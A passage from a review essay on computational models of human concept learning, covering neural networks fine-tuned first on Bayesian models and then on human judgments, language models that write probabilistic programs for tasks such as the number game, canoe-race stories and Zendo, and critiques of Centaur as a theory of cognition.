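| Network trained only on people | −31,465.2 | 0.54 | 0.221 |
| Network trained on both | −28,157.9 | 0.81 | 0.153 |

The network trained only on people has a lower correlation than the original Bayesian model but also a smaller error, probably because its predictions are less extreme. The network trained first on the Bayesian model and then on people does best on all three measures. Much of its remaining error is probably noise in the human data, since only about 11 people on average answered each question. If opinion is evenly divided, the share of 11 people who say "yes" will typically differ from the true share by 0.15 through chance alone.

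Fitting the priors alone did not narrow the gap between the original model and the two-stage network, but fitting the likelihoods as well, for a total of 518,569 parameters, closed 82% of it. *Inferring priors in compositional cognitive models* had earlier taken a similar approach to priors, using 250,000 ratings from the number game to estimate how readily people think of different mathematical operations.

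In that version, a hypothesis no longer has to be a fixed set of numbers. For instance, the hypothesis that started as "multiples of 10" could come to give 25 a small probability. The original model's main fault seems to be what its hypotheses contain, since changing how plausible they are beforehand made so little difference. The two-stage network's advantage is also limited evidence against Bayesian models, because a model that still applies Bayes' rule can achieve most of it, although half a million free parameters leave that model with few readable rules. The remaining 579 points might come from people departing from Bayes' rule or from the transformer being a more flexible learner.

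### Turning the network's answers back into rules

A better prediction is of limited use to a psychologist who cannot tell what has improved. Lake and colleagues therefore express the network's answers as a mixture of a few rules from the original Bayesian model:

network's probability that *x* fits ≈ (1 − γ) × Σ *w*ₕ × [1 if rule *h* allows *x*, otherwise 0] + γ × 0.5

The weights, *w*ₕ, are positive, add up to 1, and replace the posterior probabilities in the posterior predictive. The symbol γ is a lapse rate. A computer searches for the weights that best reproduce the network's answers to all 100 numbers, and a penalty for spreading the weight over many rules makes the decomposition sparse.

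For the examples 8, 80 and 48, the Bayesian model gives "multiples of 8" a posterior probability of 0.89. In the decomposition of the two-stage network, "multiples of 8" has a weight of only 0.26, "ending in 8" has 0.24, "even numbers" has 0.17, and other rules share the rest. If we ignore the lapse rate and the smaller weights, 56 gets 0.26 + 0.17 = 0.43, because it is a multiple of 8 and even. 38 gets almost as much, 0.24 + 0.17 = 0.41, because it ends in 8 and is even. The Bayesian model would give 38 a probability of 0.11 at most.

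The weight on "ending in 8" is surprising because 80 does not end in 8. A strict Bayesian model rejects any rule that an example breaks, but people apparently still find this one attractive. Something similar happens with 66 and 78. The Bayesian model gives "multiples of 6" a probability of 0.53 and "even numbers" only 0.05. The two-stage network's answers fit "even numbers" with a weight of 0.46, and they also fit "ending in 6", even though 78 does not end in 6.

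These weights are group averages, so they do not show whether each participant hesitated between rules or different participants chose different rules. The network also fails to predict some of people's judgments, such as their tendency to accept all the numbers in the eighties after seeing 8, 80 and 48.

To check the decomposition, Lake and colleagues applied it to the network that had only imitated the Bayesian model. They gave the network examples from known rules and checked whether the correct rule received the most weight. It did 97.1% of the time for mathematical rules but only 1.9% of the time for intervals. They expected the low figure because neighbouring intervals make nearly the same predictions. This is good evidence that the method works on a network whose answers are a mixture of the listed rules. It is weaker evidence about the network trained on people, because their answers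 may follow rules that are not on the list.

### Do people prefer simpler rules?

In the first three tasks, training on people shifted the networks towards simpler rules than the Bayesian priors favour. In the number game, "even", "odd" and "ending in" a given digit gained influence, while powers and multiples lost it. For the logical concepts, the rules that best described the network's answers had 2.2 fewer operations on average after training on people. Rules based on single features, such as "blue", gained influence, as did "everything" and "nothing". For the Shepard concepts, the share of cases best described by a one-feature rule after one block of practice rose from 0.02 to 0.17 for younger adults and to 0.05 for older adults.

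People seem to favour short rules even more strongly than the Bayesian models, which already favoured them. But inattention could explain part of this difference. A participant who stops paying attention might answer "no" to every object, which fits the short rule "nothing", and a lapse rate that assumes random answers would not correct for this.

Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025), in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, suggest nearly the opposite. They gave the logical-concept task to GPT-4, a model from 2023, and asked it to state its rule each time. For rules about single objects, the stated rules agreed with 96.3% of its answers, so they probably reflected how it chose those answers. The stated rules were also long. For "circle or blue", GPT-4 gave "blue or (yellow or green circle)", which picks out the same objects. Loo and colleagues suggest that people too may keep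 adding features to a rule to cover each new example, and may have no strong preference for short rules.

They had no usable reports of the rules that people followed, so this is a conjecture based on a language model. Lake and colleagues' evidence is more direct, because their network learned from people's answers. But when they tested the decomposition on logical concepts, all the candidate rules were fairly short, such as a single "and" or a single comparison with the other objects. If the main analysis used the same candidates, it could not have found a long string of features even if people were using one. Asking people to write down their rules, with a reward for accuracy, would be a better way to settle this.

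### New concepts and new experiments

The large lead on logical concepts comes from a fairly easy test. Of the 108 concepts, 97 appeared in both the fine-tuning data and the test, though with different objects. A network could do well on those by learning how people respond to each rule. Lake and colleagues therefore scored the remaining 11 concepts separately. The human data still improved the predictions in all five training runs, by 481.7 to 618.1 points. That is about 7% of the imitating network's score on these concepts, compared with 10% in the full test. The 11 concepts also appeared in the validation data, which Lake and colleagues used to choose which version of the network to keep, but this influences the network much less than training on them would.

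The Shepard concepts provide a harder test. Lake and colleagues trained a network on responses from a 2011 study and used it to predict participants in the study of younger and older adults, which was published six years later and used different instructions and a different way of presenting the objects. The network scored −5,331.1, compared with −5,298.7 for a network trained on other participants from the later study and −5,565.7 for the network trained only on the Bayesian model. Nearly nine-tenths of the benefit of human data therefore carried over from one experiment to the other. The network trained only on people scored −5,926.5, so the human responses were useful only after training on the Bayesian model.

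None of these networks can predict from a participant's habits as easily as Centaur can, because their input contains the examples and the correct answers but usually none of the participant's own earlier responses. In the logical task, however, the input includes up to four of the participant's responses to other objects in the same group. If participants tend to repeat their last answer, this could improve the network's predictions a little, and it would be worth checking how much.

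### How much of the benefit is Bayesian?

The network trained only on human data had neither the Bayesian model's assumptions nor any earlier training on the task. Its poor scores show that it needed some kind of pretraining, but not that the pretraining had to come from a Bayesian model, or from this one in particular.

Other kinds of preparation can also work. Loo and colleagues skipped the Bayesian stage and fine-tuned Gemma-7B, a language model from 2024, on people's answers to the logical concepts. On new sequences of objects, its predictions accounted for 84.8% of the variation in people's answers, and it followed their learning curves more closely than the Bayesian model did. Fine-tuning it on the correct answers instead made it more accurate, but it then accounted for only 57.6% of the variation. When Loo and colleagues withheld 20 rules from the fine-tuning, performance on those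 rules did not drop significantly. However, Gemma did not generalise to unfamiliar kinds of rules, such as "has the majority colour", and it never learned "same colour as another object", which both people and the Bayesian model learned.

Lake and colleagues did not include Gemma in their comparison. The published correlations do not show which network is better, because Loo and colleagues scored every group of objects, while Lake and colleagues scored only the last eight in each sequence. Gemma also has over 200 times as many weights as the other network, and it had already been trained on a great deal of text about shapes, colours and rules.

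For choices about risk and delay, *Language Models Trained to do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice* (2024) reduces the preparation even further by replacing the psychological theory with practice at the basic calculations that a rational choice requires. A comparable control for the number game would be a network trained on arbitrary sets of numbers before it was trained on any human answers.

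Lake and colleagues report informal evidence that their networks tended to predict people better after training on Bayesian models with broader priors and less noise. They suspect that this first stage mainly teaches the logic of the task, and that the human data supply the exceptions. If so, the first stage may not need an accurate theory of people's prior beliefs, and a high final score would be weak evidence for the particular prior used.

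They also say that the two stages are not a theory of how children develop. A child does not begin with a finished Bayesian solution and then adjust it to match adults' answers in experiments. To model development, they would start with a guess at what is innate and train the network on realistic experience, such as video from cameras worn on children's heads.

One proposal for the narrower question of what adults assume is to train identical networks on rival Bayesian models and then train them all on the same human data. If one network still predicted people better than the others, that would be evidence for the prior in its Bayesian model. If they all predicted people equally well, the human data would have erased the differences that came from the Bayesian models, and researchers would have to compare the networks before training them on human data.

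## Language models that propose or write the Bayesian model

Somebody has to write a Bayesian model before researchers can train a network on it. Tenenbaum chose the hypotheses for the number game by hand, and Goodman and colleagues wrote the tug-of-war program. Language models can now do much of this work. The language model suggests hypotheses or writes code, and separate software uses probability to calculate how strongly to believe each suggestion.

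Unlike a handwritten list of hypotheses, a language model can offer something plausible on almost any topic, but nothing forces its answers to be consistent with one another. When its suggestions are only candidate hypotheses, a bad one does little harm because it gets a low posterior probability, but a good hypothesis that the language model never suggests gets no probability at all.

### Translating sentences into programs

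*From Word Models to World Models* (2023), by Lio Wong, Gabriel Grand and colleagues, uses a language model only to translate what someone says or asks into code for a probabilistic program. The program contains the knowledge about the world, and Bayesian inference produces the answer.

Cedegao Zhang, Wong, Grand and Tenenbaum tried this on the problem of red and yellow blocks on a bumped table, described in words instead of pictures. Suppose a description puts several tall stacks of red blocks near the middle of the table and a few short stacks at the edge, with yellow blocks making up less than half of the short stacks. A reader would probably expect more red blocks to fall. If only one of the tall stacks contained red blocks, the reader might expect more yellow ones to fall. The language model wrote code that built such scenes, and a physics simulation predicted which blocks would fall.

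A phrase like "a tall stack" doesn't specify a height, so one translation might sample a height between 6 and 10 blocks and another between 8 and 15 (numbers invented for this example). The researchers therefore averaged over a few translations and a few simulations of each. Tenenbaum reports that the results matched people's judgments almost as well as in the study with pictures, but he gives no number.

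Tenenbaum contrasts this success with the poor results of vision-language models on simpler questions about towers, and points out that even small language models could translate the descriptions. But the vision-language models had to interpret photographs, while the small models received text. The contrast is mostly evidence for the value of the physics engine, which people had written for exactly this kind of question. Tenenbaum concedes that in every area where such models predict people well, cognitive scientists wrote at least part of the code.

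### Building a model for each new situation

In *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models*, Wong, Collins and colleagues (2025) had a language model write the whole program. They suggest that people build a small model for each situation rather than use one giant model of the world. Ideally, a reasoner would calculate P(*A* | τ, *K*), the probability of an answer *A* given the situation τ and everything the reasoner knows, *K*. That is far too much to compute, so the reasoner calculates P(*A* | *M*) instead, where *M* is a small program containing only what seems relevant.

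They tested the idea with stories about sports tournaments. In one, Fey and Ollie lose the first canoe race to Lane and Jamie. Suppose the question is how hard Fey tried in that race. The system, which uses Llama 3.1 70B, gets from the text to an answer in four stages:

1. Llama translates the result into `condition(lost({team1: ['fey', 'ollie'], team2: ['lane', 'jamie'], race: 1}))` and the question into `effort_level_in_race({athlete: 'fey', race: 1})`. Nothing yet defines losing or effort.
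2. Llama writes eight descriptions, in ordinary English, of what might matter (for instance, that stronger rowers tend to try harder), and lists which variables depend on which. It then scores the eight and keeps the best.
3. Llama turns that description into a probabilistic program that defines every term.
4. Standard software runs the program with rejection sampling, and Fey's effort in the runs where Fey and Ollie lose is the answer.

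One of the programs that Llama wrote gives weak rowers a 0.8 probability of making little effort, average rowers 0.2 and strong rowers 0.05. This example adds the assumptions that the three types are equally common, that they row at speeds of 2, 4 and 6 with full effort and at half those speeds with little effort, and that the pair with the higher average speed wins. The probability that Fey makes little effort is 0.35 before the race and rises to 0.54 among the runs in which Fey and Ollie lose. If the story adds that Fey had already pulled a shoulder muscle, the program can cut Fey's speed by 30%, as another of Llama's programs does. The probability then falls to 0.46, because the injury partly explains the defeat.

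In two experiments, with 78 and 80 participants, people judged stories about tug-of-war, canoe racing and biathlon. The stories in the first experiment explained in detail how strength and effort affect the results, while those in the second left most of that out. The system's average answers generally agreed with people's about as well as one half of the participants agreed with the other half. This is a fairly lenient standard, because the human answers were noisy.

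Wong and colleagues also had Llama answer the questions without writing a program, either directly or after reasoning in words. The program-writing system had a clearer advantage for canoe racing than for tug-of-war, and little or none for biathlon. They point out that Llama's training data may have included the published tug-of-war experiments, which would make canoe racing the better test.

Llama by itself tended to overreact to upsets. In one canoe story, a rower's team usually beat a second rower's teams but lost once. People judged the second rower to be weak, but Llama judged that rower to be strong and predicted that they would win the next race. A program that gives each rower a fixed strength and a varying effort can attribute the loss to low effort in that race.

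In a third experiment, 20 people acted as sports commentators and added facts that changed their own predictions, such as that a rower had hardly slept or that another athlete had taken an energy drink. Tenenbaum quotes another comment in which an athlete comes down with a stomach virus between rounds. A handwritten model with no variable for illness cannot use that fact. Wong and colleagues selected 9 of the 81 comments and asked another 20 people to judge the extended stories. On these stories, the program-writing system had its largest advantage over Llama on its own.

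This is good evidence that the system can handle facts its designers did not foresee, but weaker evidence that the probability calculations explain its whole advantage. The program-writing system received worked examples from other sports, with finished programs, whereas Llama alone received only the instructions given to people. The system also failed to interpret comments about timing, such as an ankle injury in the fourth match, until the researchers added an example of how to represent the order of events. A fairer comparison would give Llama the same examples when it works alone.

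Some programs also failed to match the descriptions they came from. For instance, the code might not calculate a team's average speed even though, according to the description, that average decides the race. The programs were also too similar to one another. When the detailed explanation was missing, people's judgments about canoe racing changed somewhat, probably because they filled the gaps in different ways, but the system's judgments hardly changed.

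### Revising a few hypotheses as evidence arrives

In the sports experiments, people and models received all the evidence at once. *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues, 2026) models learning from one example at a time. Each hypothesis is a short English description, such as "multiples of 3", paired with a Python program that implements it. The prior favours short descriptions, and running the program gives the likelihood.

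The method, called sequential Monte Carlo, keeps a small set of hypotheses, known as particles:

1. After the first example, GPT-4 suggests an initial set.
2. When another example arrives, GPT-4 revises some of the hypotheses, mainly those that fit badly.
3. The software weights each hypothesis by its prior and its fit to the evidence so far, with a correction for how GPT-4 came to propose it.
4. The software draws a new set at random in proportion to the weights, so that good hypotheses multiply and poor ones tend to disappear. It then returns to step 2.

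For example, in the game Zendo, players try to find a hidden rule about scenes of coloured blocks. Suppose the set of hypotheses contains three copies of "there is a blue block" and one of "a blue block touches a red block", all with equal weight. The next scene has a blue block touching a green one, and it breaks the hidden rule. The model treats rules as fuzzy, so with its typical settings, a scene has a 0.3 probability of breaking the hidden rule if it satisfies a hypothesis and a 0.9 probability if it doesn't. Each of the three copies therefore gets a weight of 0.3, for a total of 0.9, and the fourth hypothesis also gets 0.9. In a new set of four, each of the two rules will fill two places on average.

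With enough particles, this procedure approximates Bayes' rule. With only a few, the result depends on which hypotheses happened to survive the early examples.

**List functions.** In these tasks, people see how a hidden procedure changes one list of numbers into another, then apply it to new lists. Piriyakulkij and colleagues used 250 tasks from a 2024 study by Joshua Rule and colleagues, whose model searches through as many as 500,000 programs after each example. Their model, guided by GPT-4, used only five proposals but was much better than Rule's at predicting which tasks people would find easy or hard. They also compared how accuracy changed from example to example on 100 of the tasks, and their model matched people's learning curves best on 70 of them. The fit was worse when the model processed all the examples together.

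However, the numbers 5 and 500,000 do not measure the same kind of effort. GPT-4 had learned from an enormous amount of text and code before it saw any of these tasks, so much of the search had in effect already taken place. The result makes it plausible that people consider only a few hypotheses, as long as they can think of good ones, but it does not explain how they acquire that ability.

The order of independent examples affects what people infer from them, though it would not affect an ideal Bayesian. In an experiment by Pratiksha Thaker and colleagues, some people saw the numbers 30, 31, 33, 24, 21, 36 and 39 one by one. They tended to settle on "numbers around 30" and keep that idea even after seeing several multiples of 3. Others saw the same numbers with 31 second to last. They settled on "multiples of 3" and disregarded the 31.

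A small set of particles can produce this effect. If 31 comes early, "multiples of 3" may drop out of the set before the later numbers can support it. If 31 comes late, most of the particles already hold that rule, and one exception is not enough to remove it. Piriyakulkij and colleagues reproduced both patterns. Thaker and colleagues had also found a stronger effect when people had to memorize three other numbers during the task, and the model showed the same change when its set was reduced from 70 particles to 20. This gives the memory limit some independent support. But the theory doesn't specify how many particles a distracted person has, so the direction of the change is better evidence than its size.

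### What each part contributes in Zendo

The Zendo comparison is the best evidence of which parts of the system matter. Piriyakulkij, Langenfeld and colleagues had already described it in *Doing Experiments and Revising Rules with Natural Language and Probabilistic Reasoning* (2024). Each player sees one scene that fits the hidden rule, builds and tests seven more, and then judges eight new scenes, half of which fit. The human data come from 30 people who each played with ten rules.

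The table shows what happened when the researchers changed one part of the model at a time. "Hard" rules allow no exceptions.

| Version | Average score out of 8 | Log-likelihood of people's judgments |
|---|---|---|
| People | 5.26 | – |
| GPT-4 playing alone | 4.60 | not reported |
| Fuzzy rules, all evidence at once | 4.57 | −1,660.9 |
| Fuzzy rules, one scene at a time | 5.35 | −1,478.8 |
| Hard rules, all evidence at once | 6.01 | −2,921.0 |
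| Hard rules, one scene at a time | 6.55 | −5,209.9 |
| Earlier Bayesian model with a formal grammar | not reported | −1,539 |

Thirty people made 80 judgments each, for a total of 2,400, so guessing would score −1,663.6. The version with fuzzy rules that processes all the evidence at once is therefore hardly better than guessing, although it uses the same language model as the best version. GPT-4's suggestions alone are not enough to make a model resemble people.

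The versions with hard rules play best but score far worse than guessing at predicting people, partly because they make confident predictions and apparently had no fitted lapse rate to soften them. A second measure, which is less sensitive to this problem, compares people's accuracy with the model's for each rule, on scenes that fit the rule and scenes that do not. With one scene at a time, fuzzy rules accounted for 57% of the variation in people's accuracy and hard rules for 10%. GPT-4 alone accounted for 25%. The fuzzy rules and the gradual updating both seem to matter.

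The language model contributes less to choosing what to test. The full system picks the scene with the highest expected information gain, which is how much the outcome would change its beliefs on average. If four hard rules are equally probable, a scene that two allow and two exclude would always eliminate half of them, a gain of one bit, while the system would learn nothing from a scene that all four allow. With hard rules, the system scored 6.55 when it chose scenes this way, 5.84 when it chose them at random, and 4.72 when GPT-4 chose them. When the system used expected information gain to pick from ten candidate scenes, it made no difference whether GPT-4 or a random generator had supplied them.

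Piriyakulkij and colleagues used the same calculation to choose questions for a customer in a simulated shopping task, with a language model judging how well each product fitted the answers. Their system found the preferred product more often than a language model that chose its own questions.

GPT-4's contribution as a source of hypotheses is harder to isolate. It clearly widens the range of rules the model can consider. The earlier model's grammar cannot express "the majority of blocks is red", but the new model and a group of 20 people each found that rule 30% to 40% of the time. GPT-4 may also contribute human biases, because it learned from human text. But Piriyakulkij, Langenfeld and colleagues had told it to suggest simple rules first and to avoid negative ones such as "there is no green block". They found that discouraging negative rules made the model more humanlike, so some of its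 resemblance to people came from their instructions. They could measure GPT-4's own contribution by drawing the suggestions from a grammar instead and keeping the rest of the system the same.

The researchers also varied how many times the system could call GPT-4, with 15 hypotheses per call. As the number of calls rose, the match to people's accuracy improved at first and then got worse. They see this as evidence that people reason well within a limited budget. However, the average score was 5.35 with five calls per scene and 5.28 with ten, a difference within the margin of error, so the worse match can't be explained by the model becoming better than people at the game. The comparison also rests on only 20 average accuracies, two for each rule, so the effect needs confirmation on other tasks.

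Researchers can also learn which hypotheses people consider by working back from their mistakes. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) had a language model write programs that could explain people's wrong answers to ARC, a collection of puzzles with coloured grids. Filtering reduced 93,855 samples to 8,246 distinct, valid programs. Different programs can produce the same wrong answer, though, so a program that fits one mistake may not be the rule the person followed.

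### Why the researchers left out reasoning models

Piriyakulkij and colleagues deliberately used GPT-4, a 2023 model, rather than a reasoning model, which is trained further to work through problems before answering. They did so because they think people's quick associations are closer to what a language model learns from ordinary text than to what it learns from rewards for correct answers. They also argue that probabilistic inference needs many plausible hypotheses, while such rewards favour a single best answer.

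The first reason is sensible for a theory of the mind, although GPT-4 was also trained on human feedback. The second has some independent support. *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026) compared people and reasoning models on 210 everyday inferences, each judged by at least 25 people. The models' answers varied less than people's did. But this method only requires a model to list 15 different rules when asked for 15, and a model that gives nearly the same answer each time it is asked a question might still be able to do that.

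Neither reason shows that language models in general need separate software for inference. Showing this would require testing a strong reasoning model both alone and as the source of hypotheses. Wong and colleagues, who did not test one either, expect such models to answer the sports questions better on their own but also to write better programs, so it is unclear which effect would be larger. Piriyakulkij and colleagues accept that future language models might learn to imitate sound inference. Researchers are already trying to teach language models inductive reasoning, as in *Using Probabilistic Programs to Train Inductive Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026).

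### Rational world models or larger language models?

Tenenbaum argues that intelligence starts with an ability to model the world, predict the effects of actions and choose accordingly, and that language later extends this ability. Mice do this with small brains and no language, and children do it before they can talk. Companies that scale up language models work in the opposite direction, starting with a simple method for learning patterns in data and hoping that world models and reasoning will emerge. He thinks this is why their systems are so uneven. In December 2024, OpenAI's o1 matched the top 0.1% of American high-school students in a difficult mathematics contest but could not play tic-tac-toe successfully. A year later, GPT-5.2 got a perfect score in the same contest but less than 75% in a contest for third and fourth graders.

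He calls scaling a bet worth pursuing and expects it to keep producing economic gains, and he admits that his own approach is much less developed.

One reply is that such failures go out of date quickly. Both of his examples involve models that are no longer current, and the evidence in this section against language models working alone comes from even older ones, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B. A stronger reply is that scaling produced the language models that now write the probabilistic programs. A large model with access to a computer could write and run such a program whenever a problem required one, without a cognitive scientist deciding how to divide the work between them. Tenenbaum expects coding systems such as Claude Code to help researchers build in a day Bayesian models that used to take weeks, but he objects that treating language as the source of thought and everything else as a tool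 gets the relationship backwards. That is a reasonable objection to such a system as a theory of the mind, but it is no reason to expect the system to perform worse.

His argument about learning is harder to answer, because better performance by language models does not explain how children learn so much from so little. The hybrid systems do not explain it either, since they depend on language models trained on far more text than any person could read. Tenenbaum replies that a language model can be much smaller if it only has to translate, and the study of block descriptions partly supports this. But in the canoe races the language model also has to supply the fact that tired rowers are slow, and in Zendo it has to propose the rules. Repeating those experiments with a language model trained on only as much language as a child hears would show how far the results depend on the larger amount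 of training text.

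## What a good fit to people reveals about how a system works

Many of the models described so far predict people's answers well, but this alone does not show that people reason the way the models do. Nor does an AI system necessarily reason as people do because it gives the same answers. A psychologist who infers similar reasoning from matching answers may end up with a false theory of the mind, and a user who does so may expect human behaviour from the system in situations where nobody has compared it with people.

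In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Lieto and colleagues call the user's mistake the ascription fallacy. The fallacy is to take a theory of why people give certain answers and apply it to a machine only because the machine gives the same ones.

### Same answers, different methods

Suppose Anna and Ben both work out that the whole numbers from 1 to 100 add up to 5,050. Anna adds the numbers one at a time, while Ben multiplies 100 by 101 and halves the result. They would also get the same answer for the sum up to any other number, so asking them for more such sums would never reveal that their methods differ, though other evidence would.

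| Evidence | Anna adds one number at a time | Ben multiplies and halves |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | Skipping 37 gives 5,013 | Forgetting to halve gives 10,100 |
| Timing | Longer lists take longer | Longer lists take about as long |
| Transfer to 3, 8, 20 and 41 | The method still works | The formula does not apply |
| Intervention: add 10 to the running total halfway | The answer rises by 10 | There is no running total to change |

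Errors have also helped researchers understand how AI systems work. People who glance at a red square and a blue circle sometimes report a red circle. In *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) describe vision-language models that made similar mistakes, mostly when the objects in a picture shared features. They infer that people and these models both process several objects at once and represent colour separately from shape, so the features can get mixed up. These shared errors are better evidence than equal accuracy, because a system that stored "red square" as a single unit would not be expected to swap colours. However, they only narrow the explanation to a broad class of mechanisms.

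Response times are harder to use as evidence. People take longer to confirm that a canary can fly than that it can sing, and psychologists have explained the delay by an extra mental step, from canary to bird. A language model's running time depends largely on its hardware, so Centaur's developers used the uncertainty in its predictions instead, and this uncertainty predicted people's response times well. Da Pelo and colleagues object that it comes from the same probabilities as Centaur's predictions of choices. If people are slower when they are undecided, any model that accurately predicts how undecided they are can also predict their response times, whatever its mechanism. The objection seems right, so the result confirms that Centaur's probabilities are good but adds no separate evidence about the steps that lead to a choice.

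Brain scans raise a similar problem. Centaur's internal activity predicted people's brain activity during the two-step spaceship task better than Llama's did. Orr, Pirolli and colleagues point out in *Not Even Wrong* that Centaur's developers fitted a separate regression for every person and brain region. Each regression could pick out whatever part of Centaur's activity was useful for prediction. A brain and a network doing the same task both need information about the options and the rewards, so activity in one may help predict activity in the other even if they use that information differently.

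Da Pelo and colleagues tried to show how easily such a match can arise. They gave ordinary language models example activity values for 14 brain regions, asked for 14 new values at every decision, and reported a high similarity to real scans. But if some regions are consistently more active than others, a model could do well on this test by repeating the example. Repetition would not have worked in the Centaur analysis, which predicted how activity in each region changed over time. The argument by Orr and colleagues is stronger than this experiment.

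Intervening on a system is the most direct way to tell which mechanism it uses. Researchers have found the state of a board game in the activity of networks trained on such games. But Ku and colleagues stress that finding information in a network does not show that the network uses it. To test whether it does, researchers can use activation patching, in which they replace the activity at one place in the network and see whether the output changes as expected. This corresponds to changing the running total in Anna's head.

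Neuroscientists can switch selected nerve cells on and off in animals, but psychologists have no comparable way to alter one step in a person's reasoning. Evidence about machine reasoning can therefore be much more detailed than evidence about human reasoning. Even so, *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) notes that researchers know very well what language models run on, but the procedure behind the models' decisions is still hard to understand.

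### Does predicting behaviour explain it?

Orr and colleagues argue that Centaur cannot lead to a theory of the mind, because such a theory must specify mechanisms and Centaur specifies none in psychological terms. They also think a good theory rules out some patterns of behaviour. No serious theory of memory allows people to remember long lists better than short ones, or to recall events more easily as time passes. If its training data had contained those patterns, Centaur would probably have learned to predict them.

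They then ask what anyone would learn if Centaur's predictions were poor. The fault could lie in the training data, the training method, the design of the network or any of its 70 billion weights, and none of these corresponds to a claim about the mind. This explains their title, which comes from the physicist Wolfgang Pauli.

The title overstates the case, because the trained Centaur model assigns definite probabilities to people's choices, and these can be wrong, as its errors in the card-sorting task showed. But the general method of training a large network on whatever records exist could fit almost any regular pattern. The same is true of probabilistic programs in general, though not of any particular program.

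The two models differ in how much a modeller can learn from their failures. If people blamed defeats on laziness far more often than the tug-of-war program predicts, a modeller could start by questioning the program's assumed 10% chance of laziness. When Centaur keeps using an old sorting rule, nobody knows which weights are responsible or what they would mean for the psychology of rule learning.

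A model can explain behavior without describing a mechanism, so requiring one is too strict. Tenenbaum's model of the number game describes the ideal solution and makes no claim about mental steps, but it still explains why four round numbers are so much more convincing than one. A psychologist can also work out from its size principle that the effect should disappear if the player picks the numbers. It is more reasonable to require that a model make some claim, about either the problem or the mechanism, from which people can work out what would happen under new conditions. Centaur can also make predictions for new conditions, but its predictions come without a reason to believe them.

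Orr and colleagues also object that some participants in the original experiments responded to colours or timed displays, while Centaur processed written transcripts. Centaur's developers have not tested whether people respond the same way to the text versions. This matters for the claim that Centaur simulates how people do the task, but not for forecasting the original participants' choices.

Da Pelo and colleagues go further and calculate a score for how plausible Centaur is as a model of human cognition in the two-step task:

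0.5 × 0.17 + 0.25 × 0.37 + 0.25 × 0.96 = 0.42

The 0.96 measures how closely Centaur matches people's behaviour, and the 0.37 measures how many kinds of ability it covers, including vision and movement. The 0.17 is for mechanism and reflects four requirements from research on how people do the task: learning gradually from each reward, planning with knowledge of where each spaceship usually goes, keeping information in memory, and having a limited memory. By this assessment, Centaur meets only one of them, keeping information in memory. Changing the scoring weights by 30% puts the total score between 0.32 and 0.51.

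The score is less objective than it looks. Da Pelo and colleagues gave Centaur no credit for planning because it has no explicit planning mechanism, but they did not examine its activity to check whether training had produced one. They gave it none for gradual learning because its weights stay fixed during the task, yet a network with fixed weights can keep a running estimate in its activity, as the network that learned the lengths of insects did. The low mark for mechanism therefore reflects a fair complaint that nobody has demonstrated human-like mechanisms in Centaur, but it does not show that they are absent.

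They also tried to match Centaur's predictions without its training. Five language models given information about the task's rewards had average losses of 0.54 to 0.58 per decision, compared with 0.51 for Centaur. However, when Da Pelo and colleagues removed the information about the current trial's reward, the losses of Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-5.1 rose to 0.67 and 0.69, close to the 0.69 expected from guessing. Centaur has to predict a choice before receiving the reward, so the near-match is poor evidence that its training was unnecessary. The general argument against inferring mechanism from behaviour doesn't depend on this experiment, because the network that imitates Tenenbaum's model already illustrates it.

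### Using an opaque model to improve a readable one

Centaur can still be useful for building theories even if most of these criticisms are right. If an opaque model correctly predicts choices that a readable model gets wrong, those choices follow a pattern that the readable model misses. *Automated scientific minimization of regret* (2025) describes scientific regret minimization, a method based on this idea. Researchers compare the two models one response at a time and look for responses that only the opaque model predicts.

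Centaur's developers tried this on an experiment with fewer than 100 participants. People chose between two products after seeing which of four experts had rated each one positively. The experts' reliability ranged from 60% to 90%. The developers scored the models by the Akaike information criterion (AIC), where lower is better.

1. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, suggested an explanation of the participants' choices. People pick the product with more positive ratings, and if there is a tie, they follow the most reliable expert. As a formal model, this had an AIC of 181.7 and did better than the three strategies in the original study.
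2. Centaur had an AIC of 72.5, so the readable model was treating many predictable choices as noise.
3. The developers inspected the ten choices where Centaur's advantage was greatest. People had chosen the product with fewer positive ratings, but a more reliable expert had favoured it.
4. They replaced the strict order of the two strategies with a weighted average. The AIC of the new model was 71.7, and it was still readable.

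In one of these choices, the first and fourth experts liked product A, and the second, third and fourth liked product B. Counting ratings favours B by 3 to 2, but the participant chose A. The strategy of following the best expert gives the four experts 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 points, so A gets 1.125 and B gets 0.875. Suppose a participant gives this strategy a weight of 0.9 and counting a weight of 0.1. A then scores 0.9 × 1.125 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.21 and B scores 0.9 × 0.875 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.09, so A is slightly ahead.

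The case is a good example of an opaque model revealing a fault that people can then understand and repair. The close match between 71.7 and 72.5 is less impressive, because the developers revised the readable model after looking at some of the choices used to score it. AIC penalizes the extra parameter but doesn't correct for this reuse of the data. Testing the revised model on new participants would be fairer.

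The result also leaves open how people choose. Centaur's developers conclude that people combine two simple strategies instead of adding up weighted ratings. But a weighted average of two sets of points is another set of points, so both accounts can predict the same choices. In the example, the combined strategy is identical to giving the experts 1, 0.55, 0.325 and 0.2125 points and adding them up. The original study's model of weighted adding used 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, which differ much less from one another. The experiment therefore suggests that people rely more heavily on the best experts than that model assumed, but choices alone cannot show whether they use two strategies or one set of steeply falling weights.

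In *Automated scientific minimization of regret*, a reasoning model also proposes the revisions, over several rounds if necessary. The paper reports that this produces interpretable models that match Centaur's predictions, without any human input. Automation makes testing on new data more important, because a program that tries many revisions will find some that fit by luck. Researchers also need to know what Centaur is responding to. If its advantage comes from a participant's habit of alternating between two keys, the procedure may add a term for alternation, which would improve predictions but reveal little about how people weigh evidence. A better model might also predict choices that Centaur predicts badly.

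Used this way, Centaur helps researchers find an explanation, but the readable model provides it. Orr and colleagues do not object to this use, and they count automated science among Centaur's contributions. They recommend developing Centaur as a forecasting tool for stable conditions where mistakes would do little harm.

### What people can read in a probabilistic program

Someone who reads the tug-of-war program can see that a match's result depends on strength and laziness. They can also find the 10% chance that a player is lazy and change it to 30% to see what difference it makes. A neural network trained to give the same answers might have no single weight that corresponds to this probability.

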